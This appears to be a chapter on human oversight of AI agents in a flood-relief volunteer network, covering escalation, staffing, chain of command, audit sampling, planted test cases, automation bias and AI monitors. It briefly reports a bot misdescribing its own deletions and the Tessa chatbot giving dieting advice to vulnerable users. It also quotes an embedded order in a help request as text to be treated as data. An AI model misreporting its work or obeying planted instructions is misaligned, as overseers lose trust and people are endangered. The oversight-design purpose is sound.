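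The board should have separate entries for whether a proof exists and whether the project has accepted code it can maintain. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues for reporting completion, quality and human effort as separate outcomes. It discusses a later case in which Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with occasional human direction. People were already working on the theorem in the project that had adopted the Equational Theories Project's claim system.

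Some mathematicians worry that such cases will drive people away from famous problems. A discussion on Category Theory Zulip (2026) quotes Patrick Massot advising young people to choose "less shiny projects" that AI companies are less likely to take over. Another participant explained that Massot was objecting to Math, Inc.'s work on a different theorem, the Kepler conjecture. No one has yet counted how many people have followed his advice, but a project with a claim board could check whether newcomers take fewer tasks after an agent finishes a large part of the work.

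## Handing decisions to people in time

An agent can hold a valid claim on a task and still reach a decision it should not make. For example, the flood-relief network's matching agent may find that two families need the only free boat, but it has no authority to choose between them. It must then escalate, which means passing the case or decision to a person with the authority and time to deal with it. If that person doesn't see the message for an hour, the boat may already have gone elsewhere.

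### When an agent should stop and ask

Any one of these six triggers should be enough for an escalation:

| Trigger | Example in the flood-relief network |
|---|---|
| Danger to life | A man asking for blankets mentions that his chest hurts |
| An act that nobody can undo | A caller asks for the new address of a woman who is hiding from her husband |
| Conflicting instructions | One coordinator has closed a bridge and another is sending crews across it |
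| Missing authority | Two families need the last boat |
| Low confidence | The caller's street name exists in two villages |
| A request for a person | Someone writes "can I talk to a human?" |

Only the fifth depends on how sure the agent is. Relying on it alone can leave many mistakes uncaught, though a project may be tempted to because an agent can easily attach a confidence score to each answer. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and escalates the 100 it is least sure of. If it is wrong about 40 of those and about 5% of the other 900, people can correct 40 mistakes but never see the other 45. An agent may also lack the authority to give away the boat, even when it has all the facts right.

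The other triggers should therefore depend on the agent's judgement as little as possible. Separate software can block any message that contains a confidential address, and every conversation can have a button that calls a person. Danger to life is harder to catch with fixed rules because people describe it in many ways. The network could escalate whenever a message contains a word from a set list or the agent detects danger. This would catch more cases than either method alone but also raise more false alarms.

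### Tessa and the missing helpline

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had a chatbot for vulnerable people, called Tessa, but had closed the helpline that could have taken over the chatbot's difficult cases. NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Gizmodo describes the helpline's staff as a few full-time employees and numerous volunteers. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* recounts that NEDA decided to close the helpline after the employees voted to unionise. NEDA directed people to other resources, including Tessa.

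Researchers originally designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Michigan Public (2023) reports that AI features added later led the chatbot to give weight-loss advice. Some users said it kept recommending dieting and calorie restriction even after they told it about an eating disorder, according to *USA*, Patient Safety Learning's summary of press reports. NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing the plan to replace its helpline staff, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use* (Morris, 2023).

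A confidence score might not have helped the chatbot Tessa. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* describes a user who told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!", which shows no sign of doubt. A fixed rule would have been more useful. Because Tessa was designed to prevent eating disorders, the rule could have sent anyone who said they already had one to a person, regardless of the confidence score.

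By then, though, NEDA had closed its own helpline, where that person would have worked. Keeping a small part of it open might have been enough. If 5% of 70,000 users a year had needed a person (the 5% is an invented figure), that would have been about ten a day. Ten people in distress could still be a lot of work for a few volunteers, but far less than running the whole helpline.

*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* credits the first warning to Sharon Maxwell, an activist from outside the charity who tried Tessa and posted about it on Instagram. Earlier testing had not prevented the problem. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary in the research literature, cites a chatbot suspended in 2023 as evidence that flaws can occur even after randomised trials. If the trials took place before the new features were added, they could not have tested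 those features.

### What the handover message should contain

If an agent sends a message such as "Request 1184 may need attention", the coordinator has to open the record, work out what the problem is and guess how long there is to solve it. The agent has usually gathered most of this information already.

In the example below, the woman whose oxygen will run out at 18:00 still has no crew. The agent knows of a suitable boat, but its crew has already accepted another job, which the agent is not allowed to cancel.

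| Part of the message | Example, sent at 14:15 |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Should Crew 7 take oxygen to request 1184 before pumping out a cellar? Yes or no |
| Deadline | 14:30, when Crew 7 leaves for the cellar. The next boat is free at 17:00 and needs 50 minutes to get there |
| Facts and their sources | Oxygen lasts until about 18:00 (the caller, at 14:02; nobody has confirmed this). The road is under water (Crew 3, at 13:40). Crew 7 has a boat and two cylinders (its own check-in, at 08:00) |
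| Already done | Offered the request to Crew 3, which did not answer by 14:13. Told the caller that no crew has accepted yet |
| If nobody replies | At 14:20, the agent asks the second coordinator. At 14:25, it asks Crew 7 to wait until 14:45. It will not cancel the cellar job |

The deadline is much earlier than 18:00 because it depends on when the good option disappears. A boat that set out at 17:00 would arrive ten minutes before the oxygen ran out, with no time for a wrong turn. The deadline also has to leave time to try someone else, so the agent can't spend all 15 minutes waiting for the first coordinator.

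The agent should give the source and time of each fact so the coordinator can judge how far to trust it. Crew 3's report about the road is 35 minutes old, and water can rise or fall a lot in that time. The agent should also mark unconfirmed information and keep the caller's own words in the record in case its summary left something out.

### How many volunteers it takes to answer

With the stricter threshold for urgent requests, the network would send people 285 cases a day, or about 12 an hour. At ten minutes each, these would take 120 minutes of work every hour, which looks like exactly as much as two volunteers can do.

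Two volunteers would be enough if a case arrived every five minutes and each took exactly ten. But real cases come in clusters, and some take half an hour. If both volunteers are idle from 14:00 to 14:10, they can't use that time later, when five cases arrive together. With no spare time to catch up, their backlog will tend to keep growing.

The Erlang C formula, which call centres use for staffing, gives the chance that a case has to wait. It assumes that cases arrive at random, handling times vary a lot around the average and volunteers take cases in order. The load *a* is the number of volunteers the work would keep busy full-time, here 2, and *c* is the number on duty, here 3.

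Let *B* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*) = (8 / 6) × 3 = 4

Let *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*² / 2 = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 (this sum has *c* terms)

chance of waiting = *B* / (*S* + *B*) = 4 / 9, or about 44%

Three volunteers can handle 18 cases an hour, six more than arrive. The average wait is the chance of waiting divided by that spare capacity, or (4 / 9) / 6 hours, which is about 4.4 minutes. This average includes cases that a volunteer takes immediately. The others wait ten minutes on average, and about one in ten of all cases waits more than 15 minutes.

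| Escalations per hour | Volunteers on duty | Cases that wait | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 2 | Almost all, eventually | Keeps growing |
| 12 | 3 | 44% | 4.4 minutes |
| 12 | 4 | 17% | 0.9 minutes |
| 15 | 3 | 70% | 14 minutes |
| 24 | 3 | Almost all, eventually | Keeps growing |
| 24 | 5 | 55% | 5.5 minutes |
| 24 | 6 | 28% | 1.4 minutes |

With three volunteers, increasing the number of cases by a quarter, from 12 to 15 an hour, more than triples the average wait. Small cuts in handling time have a similarly large effect. If better handover messages reduced it from ten minutes to eight, the average wait at 12 cases an hour would fall from 4.4 minutes to about 1.6.

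The order in which volunteers take cases also matters. If three of the 12 cases each hour were life-threatening and volunteers always took them next, those cases would wait 1.8 minutes on average and the others 5.3. This takes no extra volunteer time, but it depends on the agent marking the right three cases.

A surge is worse than the table suggests, because the backlog remains after the surge ends. If a river bursts its banks and escalations double to 24 an hour for two hours, three volunteers fall behind by six cases an hour. By the end of the surge, about 12 extra cases are waiting, and a new case waits roughly 40 minutes. When arrivals drop back to 12 an hour, the volunteers need another two hours to catch up. A fourth volunteer who joined halfway through would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it until the surge ended.

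The network should therefore call in reserves early, for example when four cases are waiting, and ask for enough people to handle cases faster than they are now arriving. It should also check whether the surge is real. A faulty update could make the sorting agent escalate every second request, and 12 extra volunteers would then spend the night reviewing routine requests, such as those for blankets.

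### Why a chat channel may reach nobody

Agents' escalations can go unanswered in a general chat channel, which some projects would choose because all the volunteers are there. People mute busy channels, and new messages soon push old ones off the screen. Volunteers who do see an escalation may assume that someone else is dealing with it (the bystander effect).

Suppose 40 people are in the channel and each independently has a 3% chance of taking up the case within five minutes. The chance that nobody does is 0.97^40, or about 30%. At 3 a.m., with five people awake, it is 86%. If the agent instead calls a volunteer on duty and then a backup, and each independently answers 95% of calls in time, both would miss one call in 400.

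Those two chances are not fully independent, since a failed phone mast could cut off both people. The backup should be on a different phone network or have a radio. The channel can still be useful for keeping everyone informed, if one named person must accept each escalation, the way a crew leader accepts a job.

### The Incident Command System

Emergency services had to work out who answers to whom long before AI agents existed. In the United States, they use the Incident Command System, a standard structure for managing people from different organisations at the scene of an emergency. It is part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which grew out of a Californian firefighting programme of the 1970s. *Course Introduction*, a training course from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), still teaches the 2017 edition of NIMS.

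Either one incident commander or a group from several organisations takes overall charge. Under FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, everyone else reports to only one supervisor, so nobody has to choose between conflicting orders. The guideline is about five people per supervisor, but the best number can vary with the task, the hazards and the distances involved. At that ratio, 100 volunteers in the field would need 20 team leaders reporting to four supervisors, who would report to one commander.

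People check in when they arrive and out when they leave, so the commander knows who is there. They should come only when someone with authority requests them. Even well-meant help can overburden the commander if no one requested it.

When command changes hands, the outgoing commander should brief the new one face to face if possible. FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview* lists what the briefing covers, including the current situation, objectives, assignments, incoming resources and possible problems. Everyone involved should know when the change takes effect. Command doesn't change just because a more qualified person arrives.

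The structure will probably remain in use for some time. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) says that the law requires the department to comply with NIMS. A review of FEMA published in May 2026, as summarised by NSDA (2026), an association of American special districts, would keep the NIMS standards and add volunteer responders to a national database of qualifications. A relief network that already uses the same structure could join an official response with less confusion.

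### Where an agent fits in the chain of command

FEMA wrote these rules for people, teams and equipment, so applying them to an agent requires inference. An agent has no authority of its own, like equipment, but it receives instructions and reports back, like a team member.

| Official guidance | Inference for the flood-relief network's agents |
|---|---|
| Each person has one supervisor | Each agent takes instructions from one named coordinator per shift |
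| About five subordinates per supervisor | A coordinator who supervises an agent should have fewer people to supervise, depending on how often it escalates |
| People check in and out | The shift board lists every running agent, its supervisor and its operator |
| Nobody deploys without a request | An outsider's agent may submit requests for help but may not take tasks or contact crews |
| Everyone learns when command changes | The agent's escalations switch to the new coordinator at the same minute |

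The last row is easy to forget. If the evening coordinator takes over at 17:00 and nobody updates the agent, an escalation at 17:05 will go to the outgoing coordinator, who is driving home. The outgoing coordinator should also hand over open escalations one by one, with their deadlines.

Only the supervising coordinator should give an agent operational orders. The agent's operator can repair it or change its settings, but shouldn't tell it to favour their own street. Other volunteers who want the agent to do something can ask the coordinator. The agent should treat text in a request for help as information rather than an order, even if it reads "cancel all other boats and come here first".

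An agent should not direct volunteers on its own authority. It may pass on a coordinator's order with the coordinator's name attached, and remind crews of jobs they have accepted. If the agent could also issue its own orders, a crew might hear "stay by the school" from its leader and "go to the bridge" from the agent. Having one supervisor is meant to prevent such conflicts. A volunteer sent into floodwater also takes a physical risk, and should know which person decided it was worth taking.

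For routine work, one could fairly object that drivers already obey navigation software without asking who is in command. A coordinator could order each free van to take the next blanket delivery on the list, and the agent could then tell drivers which delivery is next. The coordinator has still made the decision, once for the whole shift, and any driver who thinks a delivery is unsafe can refuse it and call the coordinator.

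Older training material also covers absences. *ICS 300* requires a deputy to be as capable of the role as the person they stand in for, so an agent that may only propose assignments can't be the deputy of a coordinator who makes them. Under FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006), when a position is unfilled, the level above does its work. An escalation that the district's coordinator misses should therefore go to the coordinator in charge of all the districts, not back to the agent.

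### What emergency practitioners want

Emergency managers who have considered AI mostly want people to keep these decisions. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. Under its guiding principles, AI should augment human judgement, and public officials should remain accountable for decisions based on AI. It also recommends that a person validate AI output before anyone acts on it.

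Some participants were already working this way. One jurisdiction had an experienced planner check a language model's assessments of its emergency plans. In one city, public safety organisations were building dispatch software that would automatically send notifications a person had approved. A nonprofit was building AI tools to track its volunteers as they mobilised and stood down, which could help with check-in. Participants worried that staff, especially less experienced ones, would miss a model's errors and base decisions on them.

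Finding people to do the checking is difficult. Greenberg and Anderson cite a study in which more than half of local emergency management agencies had at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter had no dedicated staff. An emergency manager working alone and doing nothing else could handle at most six ten-minute escalations an hour. If such an agency requires a person to approve everything, approvals may have to wait until morning.

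Handing a case to another organisation is likely to be harder still. Jensen and colleagues surveyed AI products for emergency work and found that coordination between organisations was only weakly automated, according to a summary that Aspen Digital published. A volunteer will therefore often have to escalate a case to the ambulance service by phone. The network needs to have the number, and a volunteer who is allowed to call it, before the flood.

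These are opinions from people who took part in an initiative to promote responsible AI adoption, and most of them were not volunteers. Their opinions are good evidence of what practitioners would accept, but they don't establish how often a human check catches a mistake.

### A search in which people checked the finding

Mountain rescuers in Italy kept people in charge in a simpler way. Nicola Ivaldo disappeared while climbing alone in September 2024, and searchers failed to find him. In July 2025, Piedmont's mountain rescue service flew drones over part of the mountain Monviso and took about 2,600 photographs. Software searched the photographs for colours and shapes that looked out of place and flagged a red object among the rocks. Rescuers examined the image and sent a drone back for a closer look. The object was a helmet, and a helicopter crew recovered Ivaldo's body nearby.

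The software narrowed down where to look, while people chose the search area, judged the finding and decided whether to send a helicopter. This division was sensible because a person can look at a flagged photograph in seconds, while flying a helicopter to a red rock would have been expensive and possibly dangerous.

The case is weaker evidence about urgent handovers. Ivaldo had been missing for ten months, so the rescuers could wait for a second drone flight. If a lost climber might still be alive, a crew could prepare the helicopter while others check the image. Someone would also have to keep looking through the photographs the software had not flagged, since it might have missed a climber in grey clothing.

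Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a wildfire detection system at NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. The system detects fires from satellite images without human help and quickly alerts forecasters and land managers, who can then decide what to do.

### When nobody replies

Even a well-staffed network will leave some escalations unanswered. With three volunteers and 12 cases an hour, about 28 cases a day would wait more than 15 minutes. If the agent has a 15-minute limit, the network should plan what happens after that limit as carefully as it plans the escalation itself.

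The agent can wait, take a safe step that someone can reverse, or act without an answer.

| Response | Suitable example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A caller wants the hidden woman's address | A person in need gets no help while the agent waits |
| Take a reversible safe step | Ask a boat crew to stay where it is for 15 minutes | The held crew can't help anyone else |
| Act | Warn a crew that the road ahead has collapsed | The agent is wrong, and nobody is there to notice |

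Waiting is right when a delay does little harm and a mistake would be permanent. If the caller really is the woman's sister, she can get the address tomorrow. But waiting is a bad general default because leaving a question unanswered can also do harm, as it could to the woman who needs oxygen.

In most urgent cases, the agent should take a step that keeps the good options open. It can contact the next person on the list, ask Crew 7 to delay its departure, and tell the caller that nobody has accepted her request, so that she can also ring the emergency services. None of these steps commits the network to a decision that a coordinator should make.

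Even safe steps can tie up too many boats if the agent takes them often. Suppose the network has ten boats. Holding one for 15 minutes about once an hour takes up 3% of their time. But during the surge to 24 cases an hour, nearly every new case would soon pass the 15-minute limit. If each one held a boat for 15 minutes, the holds would take up six hours of boat time every hour, leaving 60% of the fleet idle during a flood. The network could let the agent hold at most two boats at once, and only for life-threatening requests.

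An agent can reasonably act without an answer if a delay would probably cause serious harm, a mistaken action would do much less harm, and coordinators have authorised that exact action in advance. Warning a crew about a collapsed road meets all three conditions, and a false warning would delay the crew by only a few minutes. Giving the last boat to one of two families does not meet them, because a mistake could kill someone in the other family.

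An action can be fast and correct and still cause harm. Domestic Preparedness describes a fictional flood in which an AI system sends warnings and evacuation routes directly to residents' phones. Residents leave before officials have issued any warning, and the officials then have to check the routes and match their own messages to what residents have already heard. The flood-relief network could cause the same confusion if it let an agent announce an evacuation because a coordinator was slow to reply.

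The network should be especially wary of treating silence as approval. If proposals go ahead unless someone objects within, say, 15 minutes, most would take effect unread in a surge, when road conditions are changing fastest and the agent's information is most likely to be out of date. This risk is easy to miss on a quiet day, when a coordinator reads almost every proposal in time.

If no coordinator at any level answers the agent about a life-threatening request, the agent can offer the request directly to the leader of a free crew. This departs from FEMA's rule that the work passes upwards, so the coordinators need to agree to it beforehand. But the crew leader is still a person who can see the water and refuse. The agent should leave the escalation open and record what it has done, so that a coordinator who returns to the desk at 14:50 can confirm the decision or radio the crew to turn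 around.

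## Monitoring agents with limited volunteer time

The flood-relief network's three agents each handle 2,000 requests a day, so together they take at least 6,000 actions. At two minutes per action, checking them all would take at least 200 hours a day. Software can easily record every action, but people can check only a small share.

### What to record for each action

A coordinator who wasn't there should be able to work out from the record what happened and whom to ask about it. The record of one of the matching agent's proposals might look like this:

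| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | TeamMatchBot, version 14 |
| Operator | Marta Kowal |
| Task | Propose a team for request 1311 |
| Inputs used | Request 1311 as it stood at 09:12; Crew 5's check-in from 08:40; the 09:00 list of closed roads |
| Change made | Proposed team changed from "none" to "Crew 5" |
| Approved by | Helen Osei, at 09:15, without changes |

The version number should identify the exact model, instructions and tools, so that if proposals get worse, coordinators can check whether the trouble began with an update. The list of inputs helps them check for other causes. If Crew 5 drove into floodwater because the agent used an out-of-date 09:00 road list, the agent made a reasonable proposal from bad data, and coordinators can search for every other proposal that used the same list.

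Software outside the agent should write these records, because an agent can describe its own work incorrectly, as Cyberbot II did when it deleted references. The approver's name should come from a login. When a Wikipedia bot lets other editors direct its edits, Wikipedia's bot policy requires the operator to disclose who directed each edit and to verify that person's identity in a way that is hard to fake.

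The network should also keep records of proposals that coordinators rejected and requests that the sorting agent ranked low. Without them, nobody can calculate how often the agents are wrong.

### Keeping personal details out of the log

Wikipedia can publish almost everything its bots do, because the edits are public. *User:ClueBot NG*, the page about Wikipedia's best-known vandalism-removal bot, describes a live feed that includes the bot's score for each edit. A relief network can't do this, since its requests contain addresses, illnesses and phone numbers.

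The network can keep two sets of records instead. The action log, which all coordinators can read, refers to "request 1311" and gives only the district. The case file holds the name, address and medical details, and only people working on the case or checking it can open it. The software records who opened each file. If a woman is hiding from her husband, the network could let only two named coordinators open her file.

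Private information is most likely to leak through free text. If the matching agent writes "82-year-old on Mill Lane needs insulin" as its reason, most neighbours will know who that is, even without a name. The agent could instead choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "nearest team with a boat", and leave any further explanation in the case file.

The network might delete case files 30 days after a case closes, unless someone has appealed, and keep the action log for a year. Once a case file is deleted, coordinators could still count errors but not recheck them, so they would need to finish checking before then.

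### How many actions to check

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong. A randomly chosen action then has a 0.98 chance of being right. The chance that 149 randomly chosen actions are all right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 149 times:

chance of finding no errors = 0.98^149 ≈ 0.049

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

To get the number 149, set 0.98^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*. This gives log(0.05) / log(0.98), or about 148.3, which rounds up to 149. The same calculation works for other error rates:

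| Share of actions that are wrong | Actions to check for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers. The total number of actions hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. An agent that takes 14,000 actions a week needs about the same sample as one that takes 5,000.

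If volunteers find no errors in 149 actions, the error rate is probably below 2%. If they find one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 0.1% to nearly 4%. They should then look through the log for other actions with the same cause, because the sample will miss most mistakes. At a 2% error rate, 14,000 actions contain 280 mistakes, and the sample will include only about three.

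Software should draw the sample from the whole week's log after the actions have happened, so that neither the agent nor its operator can know which ones people will check. For one agent, this comes to about 21 actions a day, or five hours of checking a week. If the operator installs a new version midweek, the count should start again, since checks of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

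### Why urgent cases need their own sample

Only 5% of the network's requests are life-threatening, so a random sample of 149 will include about seven of them. If the matching agent chose the wrong team for 10% of life-threatening requests, ten people a day would be in danger, but the sample would have only a 53% chance of including any of those mistakes.

A separate sample of 29 life-threatening requests would raise that chance to 95%. But the network should want to know about a much lower error rate than 10%. Detecting a rate of 1% takes 299 requests, which is three days' worth, so sampling would save almost no work. Volunteers should check all 100 each day, which takes about three hours and 20 minutes. The same goes for other small groups in which a mistake does serious harm, such as requests with confidential addresses. (These checks cover only requests that someone has recognised as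 urgent. Random checks of low-ranked requests have to find the rest.)

To estimate the agent's overall error rate, coordinators should weight each sample's error rate by that group's share of all cases. Suppose volunteers find 15 errors in 300 urgent cases (5%) and 3 in 150 others (2%), and urgent cases make up 5% of the total. The overall error rate is then about 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.15%. Adding the two samples together would give 4%, because two-thirds of the cases checked were urgent.

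### Planted test cases

All of this assumes that volunteers can recognise a mistake. A coordinator can test this by planting cases with known answers.

Some planted cases test the agents. For example, an invented request might ask for blankets and mention chest pain in the last line, which should trigger an escalation. The coordinator can also test the volunteers by slipping 40 actions known to be wrong into the sample they check. If volunteers approve 12 of them, they are catching about 70% of mistakes, though with only 40 planted cases the true figure could be from about 55% to 82%. At a 70% catch rate, an observed error rate of 1.4% would mean a real rate of about 2%. Volunteers would then need to check 213 actions for a 95% chance of noticing an error, compared with 149 if they caught every mistake.

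The planted errors should resemble real mistakes. Catching an obvious one, such as a proposal to send a boat up a mountain, would show only that the reviewer was paying some attention. The network could reuse errors from earlier weeks, with the personal details changed.

A planted case must never send out a real crew, so the software has to intercept it even if everyone approves it. The network should stop planting cases during a surge, when a fake request could delay a real one. It should also tell volunteers in advance that it plants cases, and treat a poor result as a reason to shorten shifts or improve the form, because volunteers may leave if they feel someone is trying to catch them out.

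### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. People may follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The planted cases will probably reveal some automation bias, because it has appeared in many experiments, including recent ones with language models.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could get advice from a language model that answered almost every question wrongly. The advice made them less willing to withhold judgement, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. Relying on such an inaccurate model was not a sensible way to save effort. For a volunteer checking an agent's work, "I can't tell" is often the right answer, because it sends the case to someone who can find out. A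 review form should therefore include "I can't tell" alongside "approve" and "reject".

Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which it affected the diagnoses of physicians using a language model, even when the model was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

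Those 38 are about 7% of the 560 assessments, but the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make people's estimates worse when they did switch wrongly. The study had too little data for a proper statistical test of either result.

An older experiment that didn't use a language model found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

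Other studies found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while most of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. Volunteers are probably somewhere in between, since they care about the result but may be checking unfamiliar work when tired. A project would do better to measure its own rate with planted cases than to use one from radiology.

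Making reviewers more suspicious also has a drawback, because they may dismiss good advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals cited by *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were without help, but correct advice made them much more accurate. People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well alone.

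### Review designs that reduce over-reliance

Reviewers can make their own decision before they see the agent's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this kind of step reduced over-reliance. Some of the evidence comes from settings far from disaster relief, such as an experiment on nutrition decisions listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Deciding first also doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice changed the minds of experts who had already made their own estimates.

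Choosing a team independently also takes time. If it adds a minute per request, doing it for all 2,000 requests would take 33 hours a day. Doing it for only the 100 life-threatening ones would take an hour and 40 minutes, which seems worth trying.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. On its own, an explanation such as "Crew 5 is nearest and has a boat" may only make a bad proposal more persuasive. If the form also shows Crew 5's position on a map of the floodwater and the time of its last check-in, a coordinator can check the explanation in seconds.

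The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as another possible remedy. The network could tell reviewers that the matching agent's most common mistake is to ignore closed bridges, which would be more useful than a general warning that AI can be wrong.

An organization can also use planted cases to compare review forms. In a training exercise, coordinators could review 100 planted mistakes with the ordinary form and 100 with a form that makes them record their own decision first. If they caught 70 with the first form and 85 with the second, the real improvement would probably be between 4 and 26 percentage points. Coordinators may be more alert in an exercise than at 3 a.m., but this should affect the results with both forms.

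### A second AI as monitor

A second AI can read all 14,000 of an agent's weekly actions and pass the suspicious ones to people. But if it uses the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's blind spots and miss its mistakes.

The first model's conclusions can still mislead a different model. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier check could change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. But suppressing this influence could also remove helpful corrections. The monitor could instead give one verdict before seeing the first agent's reasons and another afterwards, with a person reviewing any case where the two differ. This procedure is based on research on people, so a project should test it on planted cases before relying on it.

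Simple software works well alongside an AI monitor because the two fail in different ways. A fixed rule that looks for phone numbers in outgoing messages will miss an address written in words, but it will flag a phone number even if the agent gives a reassuring explanation that might persuade an AI monitor.

Reviewers should treat a monitor's flag as a reason to check the work, not as proof of a problem. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes how the organisation runs its participants' Wikipedia edits through Pangram, an AI detector. Wiki Education automatically emails people whose text is flagged, but doesn't treat the flag as proof that a model wrote it. This caution is sensible, since Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram had struggled with false positives on bibliographies, among other things.

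People should still check 149 random actions that the monitor passed. If they find several mistakes, the monitor's silence means very little.

### ClueBot NG's agreed error rate and public reports

ClueBot NG has removed vandalism from English Wikipedia since 2010. Its operators set a limit on the share of good edits that it may wrongly classify as vandalism. Software then calculates the bot's threshold from this limit, using human-classified edits that were not used to train it.

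During the trial recorded in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the bot's false positive limit was 0.25%, which one of its developers said was generally considered acceptable. As of June 2024, Wikipedia's page about the bot gave a limit of 0.1%, at which it caught about 40% of vandalism, compared with about 55% at the old limit.

Among the 100,000 edits in the earlier vandalism example, the stricter limit would prevent about 140 wrong removals, but people or other tools would have to find another 750 vandal edits. The choice of limit depends on how the community weighs patrollers' time against the risk of driving away well-meaning newcomers, so the operator shouldn't make it alone. Extra filters, such as a list of trusted users, bring the actual number of wrong removals below the limit.

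A community that copies another's threshold may not get the same error rate. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Indonesian Wikipedia to estimate which threshold would give its vandalism-removal software, Automoderator, an error rate of about 1%. The Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* applied that threshold to 4,508 edits made on Simple English Wikipedia during one week in January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, but only 509 were reverted by anyone, which suggests that the threshold was much too aggressive there.

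ClueBot NG usually leaves a warning for the person whose edit it removed. Someone who thinks the bot was wrong can redo the edit without waiting for permission, since the bot normally won't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day. They can also delete the warning and file a public report. The maintainers examine reports and may send an edit to volunteers who classify it as constructive or as vandalism.

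During ClueBot NG's 2010 trial, an editor complained that it was discouraging to fall "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal. The reports may not have improved the bot much. In *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023), a discussion on the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, a maintainer said that, as far as he knew, nobody had retrained the model since its approval. If so, the published error rates may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on today's edits.

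### Measures to watch each week

The same discussion shows why a falling reversal rate may not mean that an agent has improved. People had reversed about 16% of ClueBot NG's removals in its early days and about 8% by June 2023. The maintainer could not explain the drop, since neither the model nor its thresholds had changed. Perhaps vandals had become less persistent, or other tools had started handling the difficult edits first.

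Reversal rates also depend on whose reversals are counted. In the Wikimedia Foundation's first look at anti-vandalism bots, people reversed an average of about 10% of the bots' removals, but some of those people may have been the vandals themselves. Its 2026 analysis therefore counted only reversals by someone other than the original editor, and found rates of 1.7% on Romanian Wikipedia and 6.2% on Simple English. Other figures in the analysis imply that the Simple English bot made only about 32 removals that week, so 6.2% is probably two reversals. Excluding the original editor also leaves out wrongly accused people who restore their own edits, as ClueBot NG's page advises them to do.

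Some reversals are routine upkeep, including most of those between Wikipedia's bots. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* found that all reversals of edits by a bot called AvicBot came from AvicBot itself. A project should exclude such reversals from its count and, as the Wikimedia Foundation planned for Automoderator, count newcomers separately.

A project should count the appeals that succeed, rather than all the appeals it receives. ClueBot NG received 13,917 error reports in July 2020, equal to about 90% of the roughly 15,500 removals it made that month, at about 500 a day. The count included invalid and unreviewed reports, and it is unlikely that 90% of the removals were wrong.

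| Measure | Failure it reveals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate: the share of an agent's actions that someone else undid within a week | The agent is making mistakes, or a rule has changed without its operator noticing | Read the reversed actions, look for a common cause in the log and check the agent's work more closely until it is fixed |
| Unreviewed share: of the actions that people were due to check, the share they did not check in time | Agents are producing more than volunteers can check | Lower the agents' limits before shortening the checks |
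| Expired claims: the share of leases that ran out before the work was finished | Agents are crashing, operators are taking too many tasks, or leases are too short | Compare agents with people, then reduce how many tasks an operator may hold or lengthen the lease |
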